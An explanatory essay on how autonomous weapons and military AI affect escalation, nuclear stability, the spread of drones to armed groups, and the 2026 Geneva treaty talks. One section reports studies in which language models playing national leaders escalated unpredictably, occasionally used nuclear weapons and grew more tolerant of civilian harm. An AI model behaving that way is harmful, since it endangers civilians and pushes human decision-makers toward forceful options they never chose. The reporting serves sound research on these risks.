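Real warning systems have produced many false alarms. Kempkey and colleagues cite a count of 1,152 moderately serious ones in the United States between 1977 and 1984, nearly three a week. Altmann and Sauer mention false alarms caused by sunlight reflecting off clouds and by training tapes loaded by accident. Staff had time to find these errors because long-range missiles take up to 30 minutes to arrive and bombers take hours. A swarm already close to its target would leave them much less time.

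### When machines react to each other

Altmann and Sauer also describe how a war could start without anyone deciding to strike. Two rivals place swarms near each other during a crisis, and each swarm's software has to react to signs of an attack within a fraction of a second. One program classifies a glint of sunlight as a rocket flame and fires. The other fires back before it loses its drones, and the two governments are in a battle that neither ordered. This is a form of inadvertent escalation, in which a conflict grows beyond what any government intended. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* notes that some writers call it a "flash war".

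The name "flash war" alludes to the stock market's flash crashes, such as the one on 6 May 2010. Altmann and Sauer also give a simpler example from April 2011, when two Amazon sellers' pricing programs reacted to each other and raised the price of an out-of-print biology textbook to $23.7 million within weeks.

Simple rules can produce rapid escalation. Suppose one bookseller's program always charges 1% less than its competitor, while the competitor's program always charges 25% more than the first. Each rule makes some sense by itself, but together they raise the price by almost 24% a round, so a $100 book costs more than $23 million after 58 rounds. Two military programs that each answered an attack with slightly more force would escalate in a similar way.

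Harmful interactions between automated systems would be harder to prevent or stop in war than in a market. Rival states have no regulator to call a halt, and their armed forces can't practise against each other's real software, so they would learn how their systems interact only in a crisis. Small crashes still happen in markets, even though trading firms see their programs interact every day.

In other respects the comparison exaggerates the danger, because a price can rise without limit but a swarm eventually runs out of drones. If two groups of 100 drones attacked each other, they might destroy each other within minutes. Someone would then have to commit larger forces to continue the fight, which would give leaders a chance to stop.

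Flash escalation is therefore most dangerous if the first exchange kills many people or destroys something vital to a government, or if the larger forces also react automatically. No war has clearly begun this way, so the evidence comes from analogies like these and from simulations.

### RAND's wargame

RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) describes a wargame about a future crisis in East Asia. In the scenario, China dominated the region, the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against it, and all four had autonomous systems. Yuna Wong, the report's lead author, said in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that the researchers wanted to know whether decisions at machine speed would make a conflict escalate at machine speed.

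Japan's Sasakawa Peace Foundation has published an account of the moves in the wargame. After China declared that it would impose its will on the region, the United States launched a cyberattack to cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from its AI decision support system. The attack had little effect because the carrier was not very modern. Japan and the United States then held exercises around the Senkaku Islands with their ships' missile defences set to full autonomy, and China only watched.

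Next, China's AI directed a single destroyer to blockade a single Japanese port. The Americans could see no point in this, and the blockade failed. China turned to unrestricted submarine operations and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship. It then shot down the uncrewed aircraft that Japan and the United States sent to hunt the submarines. Japan and the United States responded by sinking a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths in the game. Wong recalled that it was "a different game after that". China fired missiles at the Japanese and American fleets, which withdrew with damage and casualties. The American side said it would have considered attacking Chinese aircraft carriers if the game had continued.

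RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in the game. The account of the moves only partly supports this. The first deaths resulted from a decision by Japan and the United States, which mostly left decisions to people. The confusion over the blockade came from a machine's strange choice, which would have been just as strange if the machine had made it slowly.

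The moves are better evidence that people can misread an opponent who follows a machine's advice, and that attacks on uncrewed targets can seem safer than they are. China may have thought that destroying uncrewed ships and aircraft carried little risk, but its rivals eventually responded by killing a crew.

RAND also judged escalation least likely when people make the decisions and machines do most of the fighting, because there is time to think and losses hurt less. The most dangerous mix has machines making the decisions while people are in the line of fire, and China was closer to that in the game. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation adds that the safer mix had a drawback, because it let China decide when to escalate. An armed force that worries about losing the initiative could therefore knowingly choose the more dangerous mix.

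To show resolve, some players changed how much autonomy their weapons had. This signal is risky because it gives up some control and may have no effect on the other side. RAND also expects machines to be worse than people at interpreting signals, especially an opponent's attempts to calm things down.

These findings all come from a single game, and there was no comparison game in which the same players faced the same crisis without AI. Neither the United States nor China had large autonomous forces in 2020, so the researchers had to imagine how the machines would behave. The game identifies ways a crisis could escalate, but it can't show how often real governments would follow them.

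### Shooting down a machine instead of a pilot

A crisis may also be less likely to escalate when the losses are machines rather than people. In wargames by the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg, players retaliated less forcefully when an opponent shot down a drone than when it shot down an aircraft with a crew. Because he compared similar crises that differed in whether anyone was on board, his games are better evidence of cause and effect than RAND's. The players didn't face voters or grieving families, though, so a real government might feel more pressure to retaliate for a dead pilot than the players did.

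One real crisis followed the same pattern in June 2019, when Iran shot down an American surveillance drone and President Trump called off a retaliatory strike shortly before it was due to begin. He said that the strike would have killed about 150 people and that this would not be proportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft.

If losing a drone is less serious than losing a crew, governments may send drones into dangerous places more often. Altmann and Sauer think today's uncrewed aircraft have already made governments more willing to use force where the risk to a crew would have stopped them. Both effects can be real, so the total danger depends on how much less serious each loss is and how much more often governments take the risk.

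Suppose two rivals have two clashes a year between crewed aircraft, each with a 10% chance of leading to war. The yearly risk of war is 19%. If drones cut the chance to 3% per clash but the number of clashes rises to ten, the yearly risk rises to 26%. With five clashes, it falls to 14%. These numbers are invented and far too high for most rivals, but they show that the risk of war can rise even when both sides respond more calmly to each clash, if clashes become frequent enough.

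### Language models in simulated crises

In a 2024 study, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five language models play the leaders of eight imaginary countries. The models tended to build up arms and escalate, often in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The models tested included GPT-4 and Llama 2, which are now several generations old.

Drinkall tested newer models a year later and measured how they chose targets. The models' tolerance of civilian harm grew in his simulations, and the rate at which they attacked civilian targets ranged from 16.7% to 66.7%, depending on the model. The countries in each simulation reacted to one another, so the growing tolerance may partly result from models facing other models. The same model might behave differently against a cautious human opponent.

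Neither study shows what a president would do, because no government has said it would let an unmodified commercial model run a crisis. The results are more relevant to the staff who prepare a leader's options. Drinkall describes Thunderforge, a Pentagon project in which language models draft operational plans and then test them in automated wargames, under human supervision. Its first users were to be the American commands for the Indo-Pacific and Europe, which would handle a crisis with China or Russia. If the software tended to propose forceful options, a president could be choosing among them without realising that milder ones were missing.

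The strongest models of late 2026 are far more capable than any of these, but they aren't necessarily more cautious. A better model may interpret an opponent's signals correctly, which could prevent some of the misunderstandings in RAND's game. It may also be better at finding an advantage in striking first. The 2024 results don't show which effect matters more.

### What Ukraine shows about attack and defence

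Much of the combat evidence from the war in Ukraine is reassuring. If drones make massed tank attacks disastrous, a government has less reason to fear a sudden invasion and less to gain from launching one. Kempkey and colleagues say such an advantage for defenders would be stabilising, although they consider it unsettled whether the balance favours attack or defence.

But a first strike can succeed even where taking ground is difficult. Operation Spiderweb captured no territory, but it reached aircraft at bases deep inside Russia. Surprise was essential because, with warning, the Russians could have moved or protected the aircraft. A war can therefore favour the defender along the front and still favour whoever strikes first against valuable targets in the rear. The advantage of striking first matters more for the threshold F/S.

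How a country arranges its forces affects how much a rival's first strike can achieve. Suppose it keeps 40 bombers at two airfields and 4,000 drones spread evenly across 400 hidden sites. A rival able to destroy 20 sites could eliminate all the bombers by hitting both airfields, but using all 20 strikes on drone sites would destroy only 5% of the drones. A country that spent its money on scattered drones would therefore give its rival less reason to attack first, if the drones could still reach useful targets.

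The weapons would also need to work without a vulnerable central network. Grauer cites the political scientist Jacquelyn Schneider's argument that new technology is most dangerous in a crisis when it makes its owner both stronger and easier to cripple. If an army depends on a few data centres or satellites, the enemy has a reason to hit them early, and the army has a reason to attack before it loses them. Similarly, if a thousand drones all depend on one command centre, an attack on that centre could disable them all. Letting each drone operate alone would solve this problem but sacrifice human oversight.

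The balance between attack and defence may also change as countries buy more weapons. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe have modelled what happens when both sides invest in the same technology. According to Grauer's summary, they find that cyber weapons would help attackers at first and defenders later, and that drone swarms might follow the same pattern. For example, defenders might have to leave gaps when they have few drones, but could cover every approach once they have many. If the pattern holds, the early years of a build-up would be the most dangerous. However, armies will use drones alongside precision-guided missiles, which mostly favour attackers, and Garfinkel and Dafoe expect no such reversal for those missiles.

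### Threats to nuclear forces

The stakes are highest where fast conventional weapons threaten nuclear ones. Nuclear deterrence depends on a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. Countries protect this ability by hiding missiles on submarines or moving them on trucks. If an enemy's drones and AI could find those missiles, a government might feel it had to launch them before they were destroyed.

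Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018) reported that experts brought together by RAND feared faster analysis and more sensors could convince countries that their nuclear forces were becoming vulnerable. Altmann and Sauer make a similar point about swarms, which could damage the antennas, sensors or air intakes that nuclear forces rely on. Even if an attacker had little confidence that this would disarm its rival, the possibility would increase distrust.

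Disarming a nuclear power would be extremely hard. Suppose a country has 100 missiles on trucks, and an attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each one, independently. The chance of destroying all 100 is only 0.6%, and on average five would survive. Horowitz gives reasons to think even 95% is too high. The attacker would have to track every launcher across a large country at the same time, pass on the locations and hit the launchers before they moved, while the defender was trying to hide them.

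Smaller arsenals are less safe. If each of 20 launchers has the same 95% chance of being lost, the chance of losing all of them is 36%. This supports Horowitz's main claim that governments confident in their second-strike capability are less likely to take dangerous risks with AI than governments that doubt it. According to NTI's *Risky Business*, he has also said that leaders who think their nuclear forces are less secure are more likely to use autonomous systems in their nuclear weapons complex.

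Submarines are harder to find than trucks. Horowitz doubts that underwater drones will make the oceans transparent soon, because small vehicles have little power, communication under water is difficult, and an effective network would need a huge number of sensors. These limits could weaken if AI speeds up research in other fields. In a thought experiment from OpenAI, AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times faster by 2030. Ten years at that rate would bring a century of ordinary progress by 2040, when the submarines that navies are building now will still be in service. That possibility is a reason to watch the technology, but it doesn't show that anyone can track the submarines today.

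A government that feared for its nuclear forces could put them on hair-trigger alert, ready to launch at very short notice with little time to check a warning. It might plan to launch as soon as its sensors indicated an attack, or give local commanders advance permission to launch. Horowitz warns that faster conventional war could encourage both, since leaders might fear losing before they could make a considered decision.

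The Soviet Union built something similar without modern AI. By most accounts, its Perimeter system would transfer launch authority to local commanders if it detected a nuclear attack and the General Staff did not respond. Experts disagree about whether the system was ever fully in service.

Haste has also weakened safeguards in the United States. Kempkey and colleagues cite the political scientist Scott Sagan's account of how the Air Force rushed Minuteman missiles onto alert at Malmstrom Air Force Base. Only one launch control centre was working and the missiles had no coded locks, so a single crew could physically launch them, though it had no authority to do so.

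Using AI in early warning would bring its own risks. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported an incoming American nuclear attack. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, reported a malfunction instead, and he was right. Horowitz worries that a future officer might trust a more impressive system too much to do the same. Such a system would have to learn from simulated attacks, because there are almost no real ones. Nobody could be sure that it would recognise a real attack or ignore a harmless event it had never seen.

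The same technology could also give leaders more time. If AI recognises a launch two minutes sooner, there are two more minutes for the second check. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, expect that autonomous systems, used properly, could make nuclear operations more reliable and reduce accidents. They also warn that the need to fight at machine speed, together with too much trust in machines, could cause unintended escalation.

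Horowitz adds that leaders don't want to lose control over nuclear weapons, and that armed forces want systems that work. These are good reasons to expect the nuclear powers to avoid full automation, as several have already promised to do. They are weaker reasons to expect restraint from a government that thinks it is about to lose its missiles. He also argues that existing nuclear plans allow for a rapid conventional defeat, but concedes that this is complicated where nuclear and conventional forces share a command network. A drone attack meant only to disrupt conventional forces could then also damage nuclear command, and the victim might not know whether the attacker intended that.

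This part of the risk depends heavily on what a country buys. Small drones that defend a coastline don't threaten anyone's nuclear deterrent, but a large network of drones and sensors for tracking mobile missile launchers does, even if its owner never plans to attack the launchers.

### The record on arms races and war

Past arms races also provide evidence, though none involved weapons like these. Michael Wallace studied 99 serious disputes between great powers from 1816 to 1965, using his own definition of an arms race. Of the 28 disputes that took place during an arms race, 23 (82%) led to war, compared with three of the other 71 (4%). That difference is very large, if it is real.

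Critics soon pointed out that Wallace had divided large wars into pairs of countries, so the two world wars supplied many of his cases. Disputes between Germany and several enemies that all ended in the same war are much weaker evidence than the same number of disputes that ended in separate wars. Paul Diehl repeated the analysis in 1983 with different methods and found that only about a quarter of disputes that followed a mutual build-up led to war. Most of the wars in his data had no mutual build-up before them.

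Even Wallace's original figures would not show that arms races cause wars. Governments arm when they expect a war, so the same hostility can produce both the arms race and the war. Toby Rider, Michael Findley and Paul Diehl took more account of this in 2011 by examining arms races in the context of long-running rivalries. According to Kempkey and colleagues' summary of that study, arms races are most dangerous within an existing rivalry, where they are associated with a markedly higher probability of war. This result is relevant to the United States and China because they are already rivals, though they may not yet be in an arms race by Wallace's definition.

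Studies of particular technologies give less cause for alarm. Grauer describes research by Caitlin Talmadge, who found that new nuclear, targeting and command technologies during the Cold War rarely created a reason to escalate on their own. They were more likely to speed up pressures that came from political and military choices. Similarly, RAND research for the US Air Force found that a single technology usually contributes to a failure of deterrence without being the main cause. RAND thought the risk was greatest when several technologies worked together, which it considered possible over the following two decades. Drones, AI targeting and faster missiles are arriving at about the same time, so the findings about single technologies are only partly reassuring.

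The Cold War also produced dozens of proxy wars, in which the superpowers backed opposing sides, and none of them became a direct war between the two. Kempkey and colleagues think this shows that the risk was high but well managed. That is possible, since 50 such conflicts, each with a 2% chance of leading to a superpower war, would still have left a 36% chance of avoiding one. But the record is just as consistent with a much lower risk.

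Kempkey and colleagues attribute the outcome partly to the hours leaders had to decide, and partly to the slack between the superpowers and the forces they supported. Faster weapons could reduce both. Kempkey and colleagues are nearly certain that smaller wars speed up the development and spread of military AI, but they consider it an open question whether this makes a great-power war more likely. They think an increase is plausible but possibly modest.

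This seems about right for military AI as a whole. The case that faster weapons make a crisis more likely to become a war is stronger for systems that could threaten a rival's nuclear forces, where the reason to strike early is easy to identify. It is perhaps weaker for short-range defensive drones, which could make a first strike less worthwhile.

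## Would cheap autonomous weapons spread to armed groups?

The cheap, short-range drones that could make a first strike between governments less worthwhile are also the easiest for armed groups to get. An armed group is an organised non-state force, such as an insurgency, a militia or a drug cartel. Many of these groups already attack with drones that people steer. According to the substitution objection, competition between states will lead to these groups also getting drones that choose their own targets.

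### What armed groups do with piloted drones

ACLED's *What's driving conflict today?* (2025), a review by an organisation that records political violence worldwide, counts 469 armed groups that attacked with drones at least once in the previous five years. Of these, 58 did so for the first time in 2025. Islamic State had already flown more than 300 drone missions years earlier, in the battle for Mosul, according to European Security & Defence (2025). On one day in 2016 it used over 70 drones there, many of them armed, and almost halted the Iraqi offensive.

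Mexico's defence ministry recorded five drone attacks by organised crime in 2020, 107 in 2021, 233 in 2022 and 260 in roughly the first half of 2023, according to a document from the lower house of Congress (Cámara de Diputados, 2023). ABC News' *Mexican army acknowledges some of its soldiers have been killed* later gave "at least 260" for the whole of 2023. That figure probably repeats the partial count, which would make the growth look slower than it was. The true number of attacks may be much higher, since people in parts of Michoacán reported near-daily attacks by bomb-dropping drones (CBS News, 2023).

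Colombia is a few years behind Mexico in drone attacks. Its defence ministry counted none in 2023, 61 in 2024 and 333 in 2025, according to The Guardian. ACLED counted fewer, but its figures also roughly quadrupled, from 38 in 2024 to 149 in 2025.

*AI-Enabled Purple Teaming for Counter-Drone Security in Sahel* (Lyammouri and Milnes, 2026) documents 245 incidents in the Sahel (the dry belt south of the Sahara) and around Lake Chad between September 2023 and early July 2026. The al-Qaeda affiliate JNIM carried out the most. The Azawad Liberation Front (FLA), a separatist group in northern Mali, attacked less often but with more skill.

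Over 90% of drone attacks by non-state groups happen in the Middle East and North Africa, according to *How Often Overlooked Non-State Actors Are Using Drones* (Horsey, Ellis and colleagues, 2025). The Iran-backed Houthis in Yemen attacked more than 100 merchant ships with drones and missiles between late 2023 and early 2025. Hezbollah, which Iran also backs, made 1,130 attacks on Israeli targets between 17 April and 15 June 2026, 629 of which involved drones or larger uncrewed aircraft, according to the Alma Center's *Hezbollah’s FPV Drone Threat* (2026). *Hezbollah’s Pivot to FPV Drones Requires Israeli Overmatch* (Institute for the Study of War, 2026) reports that small piloted drones caused most of the Israeli army's deaths in Lebanon between the April ceasefire and mid-June.

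### No confirmed autonomous attack

As of early December 2026, nobody has confirmed that an armed group has used a drone that selected its own target. The reported killings by autonomous drones, such as those near Bakhmut and in Zaporizhzhia, all involve states.

Some drone attacks by armed groups have been called swarms but were not autonomous. In March 2026 the FLA used 18 pilots to send about 25 drones in two waves against a military camp at Gao airport. Many reports called this a swarm. Lyammouri and Milnes also use the word, but they point out that NATO's definition requires the drones in a swarm to fly autonomously and communicate with each other. Hezbollah's "swarming" attacks are smaller, with three or more drones under several operators arriving close together. A commander has to approve each strike after a reconnaissance drone finds the target, which makes the process slow.

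Rida Lyammouri himself described the nearest thing to an exception, though it doesn't involve AI choosing targets. In Al Jazeera's *Are drones, AI making it harder to fight armed groups*, he said that groups in the Sahel were using offline AI tools to help drones avoid detection and jamming, and to produce training material and propaganda.

An armed group could still have made an autonomous attack without anyone recognizing it as autonomous. Investigators in Zaporizhzhia recovered the drone's computer and read its software, which is rarely done after an attack on a village militia in Mali. But a group with such a weapon would have good reason to advertise it, and none has.

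Armed groups may also have reasons to keep their pilots. Hezbollah uses its attack drones to film the results for propaganda, and a drone with no link to its operator sends back no video. A group that depends on local people for recruits and shelter can lose their support if its weapons kill the wrong people. But a group that wants to frighten a town can use software too unreliable for most armies and skip the years of testing that careful armed forces require.

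### Attempts, success and severity

Kempkey and colleagues assess catastrophic terrorism with a standard formula:

expected harm = attempts × success rate × severity

Severity means the harm done by an attack that succeeds. The formula also works for ordinary drone attacks, as figures from Lebanon show. In a few weeks of spring 2026, Hezbollah launched over 80 explosive drones at Israeli forces, and about 15 hit, killing four soldiers and a civilian, according to the Alma Center's *Special Report* (2026). About 19% of the drones therefore hit, with an average of one death for every three hits. The first row of the table uses these figures, and the changes in the other rows are invented.

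| | Drones launched | Share that hit | Deaths per hit | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hezbollah, spring 2026 | 80 | 19% | 0.33 | 5 |
| Better guidance doubles the hit rate | 80 | 38% | 0.33 | 10 |
| Cheaper supply doubles the launches | 160 | 19% | 0.33 | 10 |
| Both | 160 | 38% | 0.33 | 20 |
| Both, but new defences stop three-quarters of the drones that would have hit | 160 | 9% | 0.33 | 5 |

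Deaths were only part of these drones' effect. The drones also injured dozens of people, and fear of drones made many Israeli units move only at night. Hezbollah hoped the casualties would turn the Israeli public against the war, but the Institute for the Study of War found that the casualties had not changed Israeli policy.

Autonomy mainly raises the success rate of drone attacks. It helps most where an enemy jams the radio link. In Ukraine, for example, AI guidance made drones several times more likely to reach their targets. Hezbollah would gain less because most of its recent attack drones already use fibre-optic cables instead of radio.

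The effect on attempts is harder to judge. Kempkey and colleagues think it unlikely that skills and weapons from war zones will raise the number of attempts, because these improve execution without giving anyone a new motive. This seems right for catastrophic terrorism, which few groups want to commit, but less so for a group already fighting a war, which has plenty of motive and may be short of pilots. Ukrainian units have used software that lets one operator designate a target while a group of drones coordinates the attack. With similar software, the FLA might have needed far fewer than 18 pilots at Gao.

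The harder pilots are to train, the more an armed group would save by using autonomous drones. Lyammouri and Milnes estimate that the Gao attack took 8,600 hours of training and about 180 practice drones, or roughly 480 hours and ten drones per pilot. Their estimate is rough because it adapts Ukrainian training data to conditions in the Sahel. The Institute for the Study of War gives a much lower figure of three to five weeks to train a Ukrainian operator. It thinks that Hezbollah, which has at least 90 operators in southern Lebanon, can train more without much difficulty.

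Both sources suggest that pilots are not the main limit. Lyammouri and Milnes think a shortage of drones holds the Sahelian groups back, since the groups have shown advanced tactics but rarely use drones in large numbers. If so, software that replaces pilots would raise the number of attacks less than a cheap supply of drones would. It would still make a small stock go further, because fewer drones would miss and the group would lose fewer in training.

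### Routes from states to armed groups

Daan Kayser of PAX, a Dutch peace organisation, said of autonomous weapons in 2019 that "once you develop them, these weapons will proliferate widely", in Axios' *Avoiding the AI weapons race*. The article contrasted them with nuclear weapons, which governments can guard in bunkers. Seven years later, there is no clear evidence that armed groups have autonomous targeting, but states have only recently begun to use it in any quantity. How much an arms race would speed up the spread depends on how armed groups get the weapons.

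**Supply by a patron state.** Groups with state support, such as Hezbollah and Hamas, pioneered armed groups' use of drones, according to the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point. In Sudan's civil war, networks linked to the United Arab Emirates supply the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group, while the army gets its drones from several other states (*Drones are making Sudan's war even deadlier for civilians*, The Independent, 2026). Drones killed at least 2,670 people there in 2025, 600% more than the year before. Attacks rose by 81%, so the average attack killed almost four times as many people. The figures cover both sides, and the attacks did not require autonomous targeting.

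A race would give patrons more weapons to pass on, including older drones that their own forces no longer wanted. They would also have a reason to hold back their best software, because a client could lose it to the enemy or sell it. Cutting off a patron's deliveries doesn't necessarily end the threat. Hezbollah lost its main smuggling route when the Syrian government fell in December 2024, which probably encouraged it to invest in cheap drones instead of replacing its missiles. It now has its own workshops and a large stockpile, according to Ynetnews.

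Armed groups could get autonomous weapons by capturing them. In April 2026 the FLA and JNIM overran parts of Kidal, in northern Mali, and temporarily held an intact control station for the Malian army's Turkish-made Bayraktar drones. Such a station is of little use without aircraft, trained crews and maintenance. A small autonomous drone would need much less support, so it would be more useful to capture, unless its maker had locked the software. The software on the Russian drones in Ukraine was unencrypted. An arms race would put more autonomous weapons on battlefields, though armed groups could capture them there only during wars. States can also pass on captured technology. Kempkey and colleagues cite analysts who fear that Iran could copy captured American drones and pass the improvements to the Houthis and Hezbollah.

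**Commercial parts.** A race between states probably contributes least to the spread of weapons by this route. ACLED reports that JNIM relies heavily on a commercial drone model from the Chinese company DJI. The computer that guided the drone in Zaporizhzhia was also a commercial product, and Ruberry cites Russia's use of it as an example of how hard it is to deny technology to an adversary. If export controls can't keep such computers from Russia, they are unlikely to keep them from a rich cartel. Civilian demand for cameras, batteries and small processors would keep lowering their prices even if every army stopped buying drones.

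An arms race could add a great deal to the spread of autonomous weapons by producing software that armed groups could copy. Civilian companies sell software that recognises vehicles and people, but they have little reason to make software that recognises camouflaged armour or keeps working when an enemy tries to fool it. Armed forces pay for that and have the combat footage to train it. After one leak, anyone could copy the software at almost no cost, and no government could take it back. An armed group would still need suitable hardware and someone able to maintain the software. The copy would also become less useful as defenders changed their methods, and a group without engineers could not keep up.

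Armed groups can learn to use drones from foreign wars and from each other. Members of Latin American cartels reportedly joined Ukraine's International Legion to learn to fly attack drones, though this can't explain most of the rise in drone use in Mexico, which came earlier. Ukraine also reportedly sent about 20 operators and 150 drones to the Syrian rebels of Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, who had been making their own drones since 2019. In Somalia, al-Shabaab and the local branch of Islamic State are working with the Houthis to develop drones, according to ADF Magazine, and in the Sahel the delay before one group adopts another's methods has fallen to as little as two months.

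Kempkey and colleagues conclude that human skill, not AI, has spread from war zones so far. Peacetime competition between the United States and China would add little to that spread, because people learn these skills by fighting. Autonomy would make piloting skill less important, but an armed group would still have to find targets, protect its crews and learn how the enemy defends itself.

Fibre-optic drones suggest how fast a useful method can spread. They became common in Ukraine, and the FLA had them by July 2025. In June 2026, *Frustrating Israel, fiber-optic killer drone technology has arrived in southern Lebanon* (Stracquadanio, 2026) reported that they had reached southern Lebanon. Targeting software might take longer to spread because it is more complicated than a cable, but it is also easier to send across a border.

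Mass production affects several of these routes, as well as the shortage of drones that limits groups in the Sahel. The Pentagon's Drone Dominance programme is meant to buy about 340,000 small drones over two years. If 1% of them eventually leaked through theft, corrupt sales or gifts to allies, armed groups would have 3,400 more, enough for 136 attacks the size of the one at Gao. The 1% is invented, and a careful army might lose far fewer. Prices could rise at first if armies bought up motors and batteries that civilians and armed groups also use, but larger factories and competition among suppliers should lower prices over time.

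### Could a swarm become a weapon of mass destruction?

The size of an attack with piloted drones depends on how many trained people a group has, but if drones find their own targets, it depends mostly on how many drones the group can afford. A few people might then be able to kill thousands, which until now has usually required an army or a weapon such as a nuclear bomb. This is the argument for treating large autonomous swarms as weapons of mass destruction, and it applies even if each drone carries only a small explosive.

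Armed groups' drone attacks are still far from that scale. At Hezbollah's rate of five deaths for 80 launches, killing 1,000 people would take 16,000 drones, or 640 times as many as the FLA flew at Gao. Unprotected civilians would be more vulnerable than soldiers, and autonomy would raise the hit rate. But even if 75% of the drones hit and each hit killed one person, killing 1,000 people would take more than 1,300 drones. Buying, storing and launching that many without anyone noticing would be a major operation, and the groups best able to do it are those backed by a state.

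A 2019 workshop held by the United Nations and two research institutes reached a similar view. Its participants worried about lone attackers using AI, though less so because such attackers could not use it on a large scale. They thought arms racing between states was the more serious problem (UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *The Militarization of Artificial Intelligence* (2019)). Cheap drones were not yet in mass production. The point about scale still seems correct for individuals, but less certain for a group that controls territory or has a generous patron.

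Zachary Kallenborn and Philipp Bleek have also warned that swarms could deliver chemical, biological or radiological agents, which could make an attack much more severe without requiring thousands of drones. Autonomy would help only with delivery, though. A group would first have to obtain a dangerous agent, which has been much harder. Whether advanced AI models could make such agents easier to obtain is a question about the frontier race more than about autonomous weapons.

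Kempkey and colleagues consider an increase in severity unlikely while only conventional skills spread from war zones, but "a realistic possibility" once AI spreads from them too. They add that their ratings express how confident they are that a term will rise, not how far it will rise. A swarm that killed 50 people instead of five would be an increase in severity but still far from mass destruction.

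### Defences

States in an arms race also pay for defences, which made up a large part of the Pentagon's drone request for fiscal 2027. Effective defences are hard to build, even for a rich country. Israel tested over 100 countermeasures, but Hezbollah's piloted drones still threatened its troops in August (Crissy, *Israel tested over 100 countermeasures, but Hezbollah FPV drones still threaten troops*, 2026). By November Israel was installing radars and protective nets against possible attacks by dozens or even hundreds of drones (Asharq Al-Awsat, *Israel Fortifies Defenses Against ‘Swarms of Hezbollah Drones’*, 2026).

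Lyammouri and Milnes simulated how well different levels of counter-drone equipment would protect military bases, mines, pipelines and towns in the Sahel. A system that combined several ways of detecting and stopping drones cut expected losses by 48 to 89%, depending on the site. It stopped about 90% of ordinary drones but only 51% of those on fibre-optic cables, which emit no radio signal to detect or jam. An autonomous drone with no radio would have the same advantage without being tied to a cable. If the system stopped the same share of these drones, 49 in every 100 would get through, compared with about 10 in every 100 ordinary drones.

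Autonomy would help armed groups most against well-defended targets. A piloted drone already gets through to an undefended base nearly every time, so a group has little reason to pay for anything better. This may partly explain why groups in the Sahel have not needed autonomous weapons, and it suggests that better jammers would increase demand for such weapons, as they did in Ukraine.

Interceptors and guns don't depend on a radio signal, but a site can run out of interceptors and ammunition. A site with the integrated system would have about six interceptors ready, so at least 19 of 25 attacking drones would not have one fired at them. At Gao, a Russian anti-aircraft system reportedly shot down 12 drones, and satellite pictures taken the next day showed no major damage, but few sites in the region have anything comparable. Smoke grenades are a much cheaper form of protection. In the simulation,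 giving them to soldiers and training the soldiers to hide behind the smoke reduced casualties by 17 to 25%, even at sites with no other equipment.

The people most exposed to armed groups are unlikely to get the best defences an arms race produces. About 98% of deaths from terrorism occur in countries already in conflict, according to figures that Kempkey and colleagues cite, and many of those countries are poor. Defenders used counter-drone systems in only ten of the 245 incidents in the Sahel and around Lake Chad. American or Chinese spending on interceptors would help these countries only if someone gave them the equipment, or sold it at a price they could afford, and trained their soldiers to use it.

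## Can governments agree to limit autonomous weapons?

A race in autonomous weapons would be less dangerous if governments agreed on what the weapons may do. For more than a decade they have discussed this in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose members add a separate protocol for each kind of weapon they want to restrict. The CCW's 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. In November 2026 they met to decide whether to start negotiating a protocol on autonomous weapons. They agreed to keep working until 2028 but did not agree on whether the result will be binding.

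### The Geneva conference

On 29 October, before the conference, 163 countries voted in a committee of the UN General Assembly for negotiations on an "instrument", with five against and nine abstaining (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). Fewer have endorsed a binding treaty. Løvold (2026), in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*, put the number at 130 worldwide, and Stop Killer Robots counted 98 halfway through the conference (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. The Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee proposed a slower schedule, with a draft by 2028.

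Russia first objected to the procedure. In the week before the main conference opened on 16 November, it stalled two smaller CCW meetings by demanding limits on when observers could speak. The demand was aimed at the European Union, which uses its speaking time to condemn the war in Ukraine. A Russian representative complained that the EU had "continued to abuse its status as an observer" (Løvold, 2026, *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty*). When the main conference opened, Russia blocked its agenda too, and delegates had to continue informally.

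The proposal then grew weaker over two days. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, gives the most detailed account, though he works for a group that campaigns for a treaty. By Thursday evening, "consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument" as an alternative to "protocol". On Friday and into the night, the draft changed from a "framework protocol" to a protocol, and then to an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. At about two on Saturday morning, the chair's text still proposed to negotiate an instrument with prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly rejected the words "negotiate", "prohibitions" and "restrictions", and all three were gone by 3:30. The final mandate is to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

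Supporters accepted this because they feared getting nothing. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, had told delegates that they could not leave "with empty hands" (The Straits Times, *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline*, 2026). Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni presided, and his country's foreign ministry called the outcome a "significant step forward" in a statement (Ziegler, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, 2026). Thöni expects the work to separate weapons that humanitarian law forbids from those that states could regulate (The New Indian Express, *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, 2026). Campaigners quoted by ABC News thought the conference had merely put off the problem for two years (*Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026).

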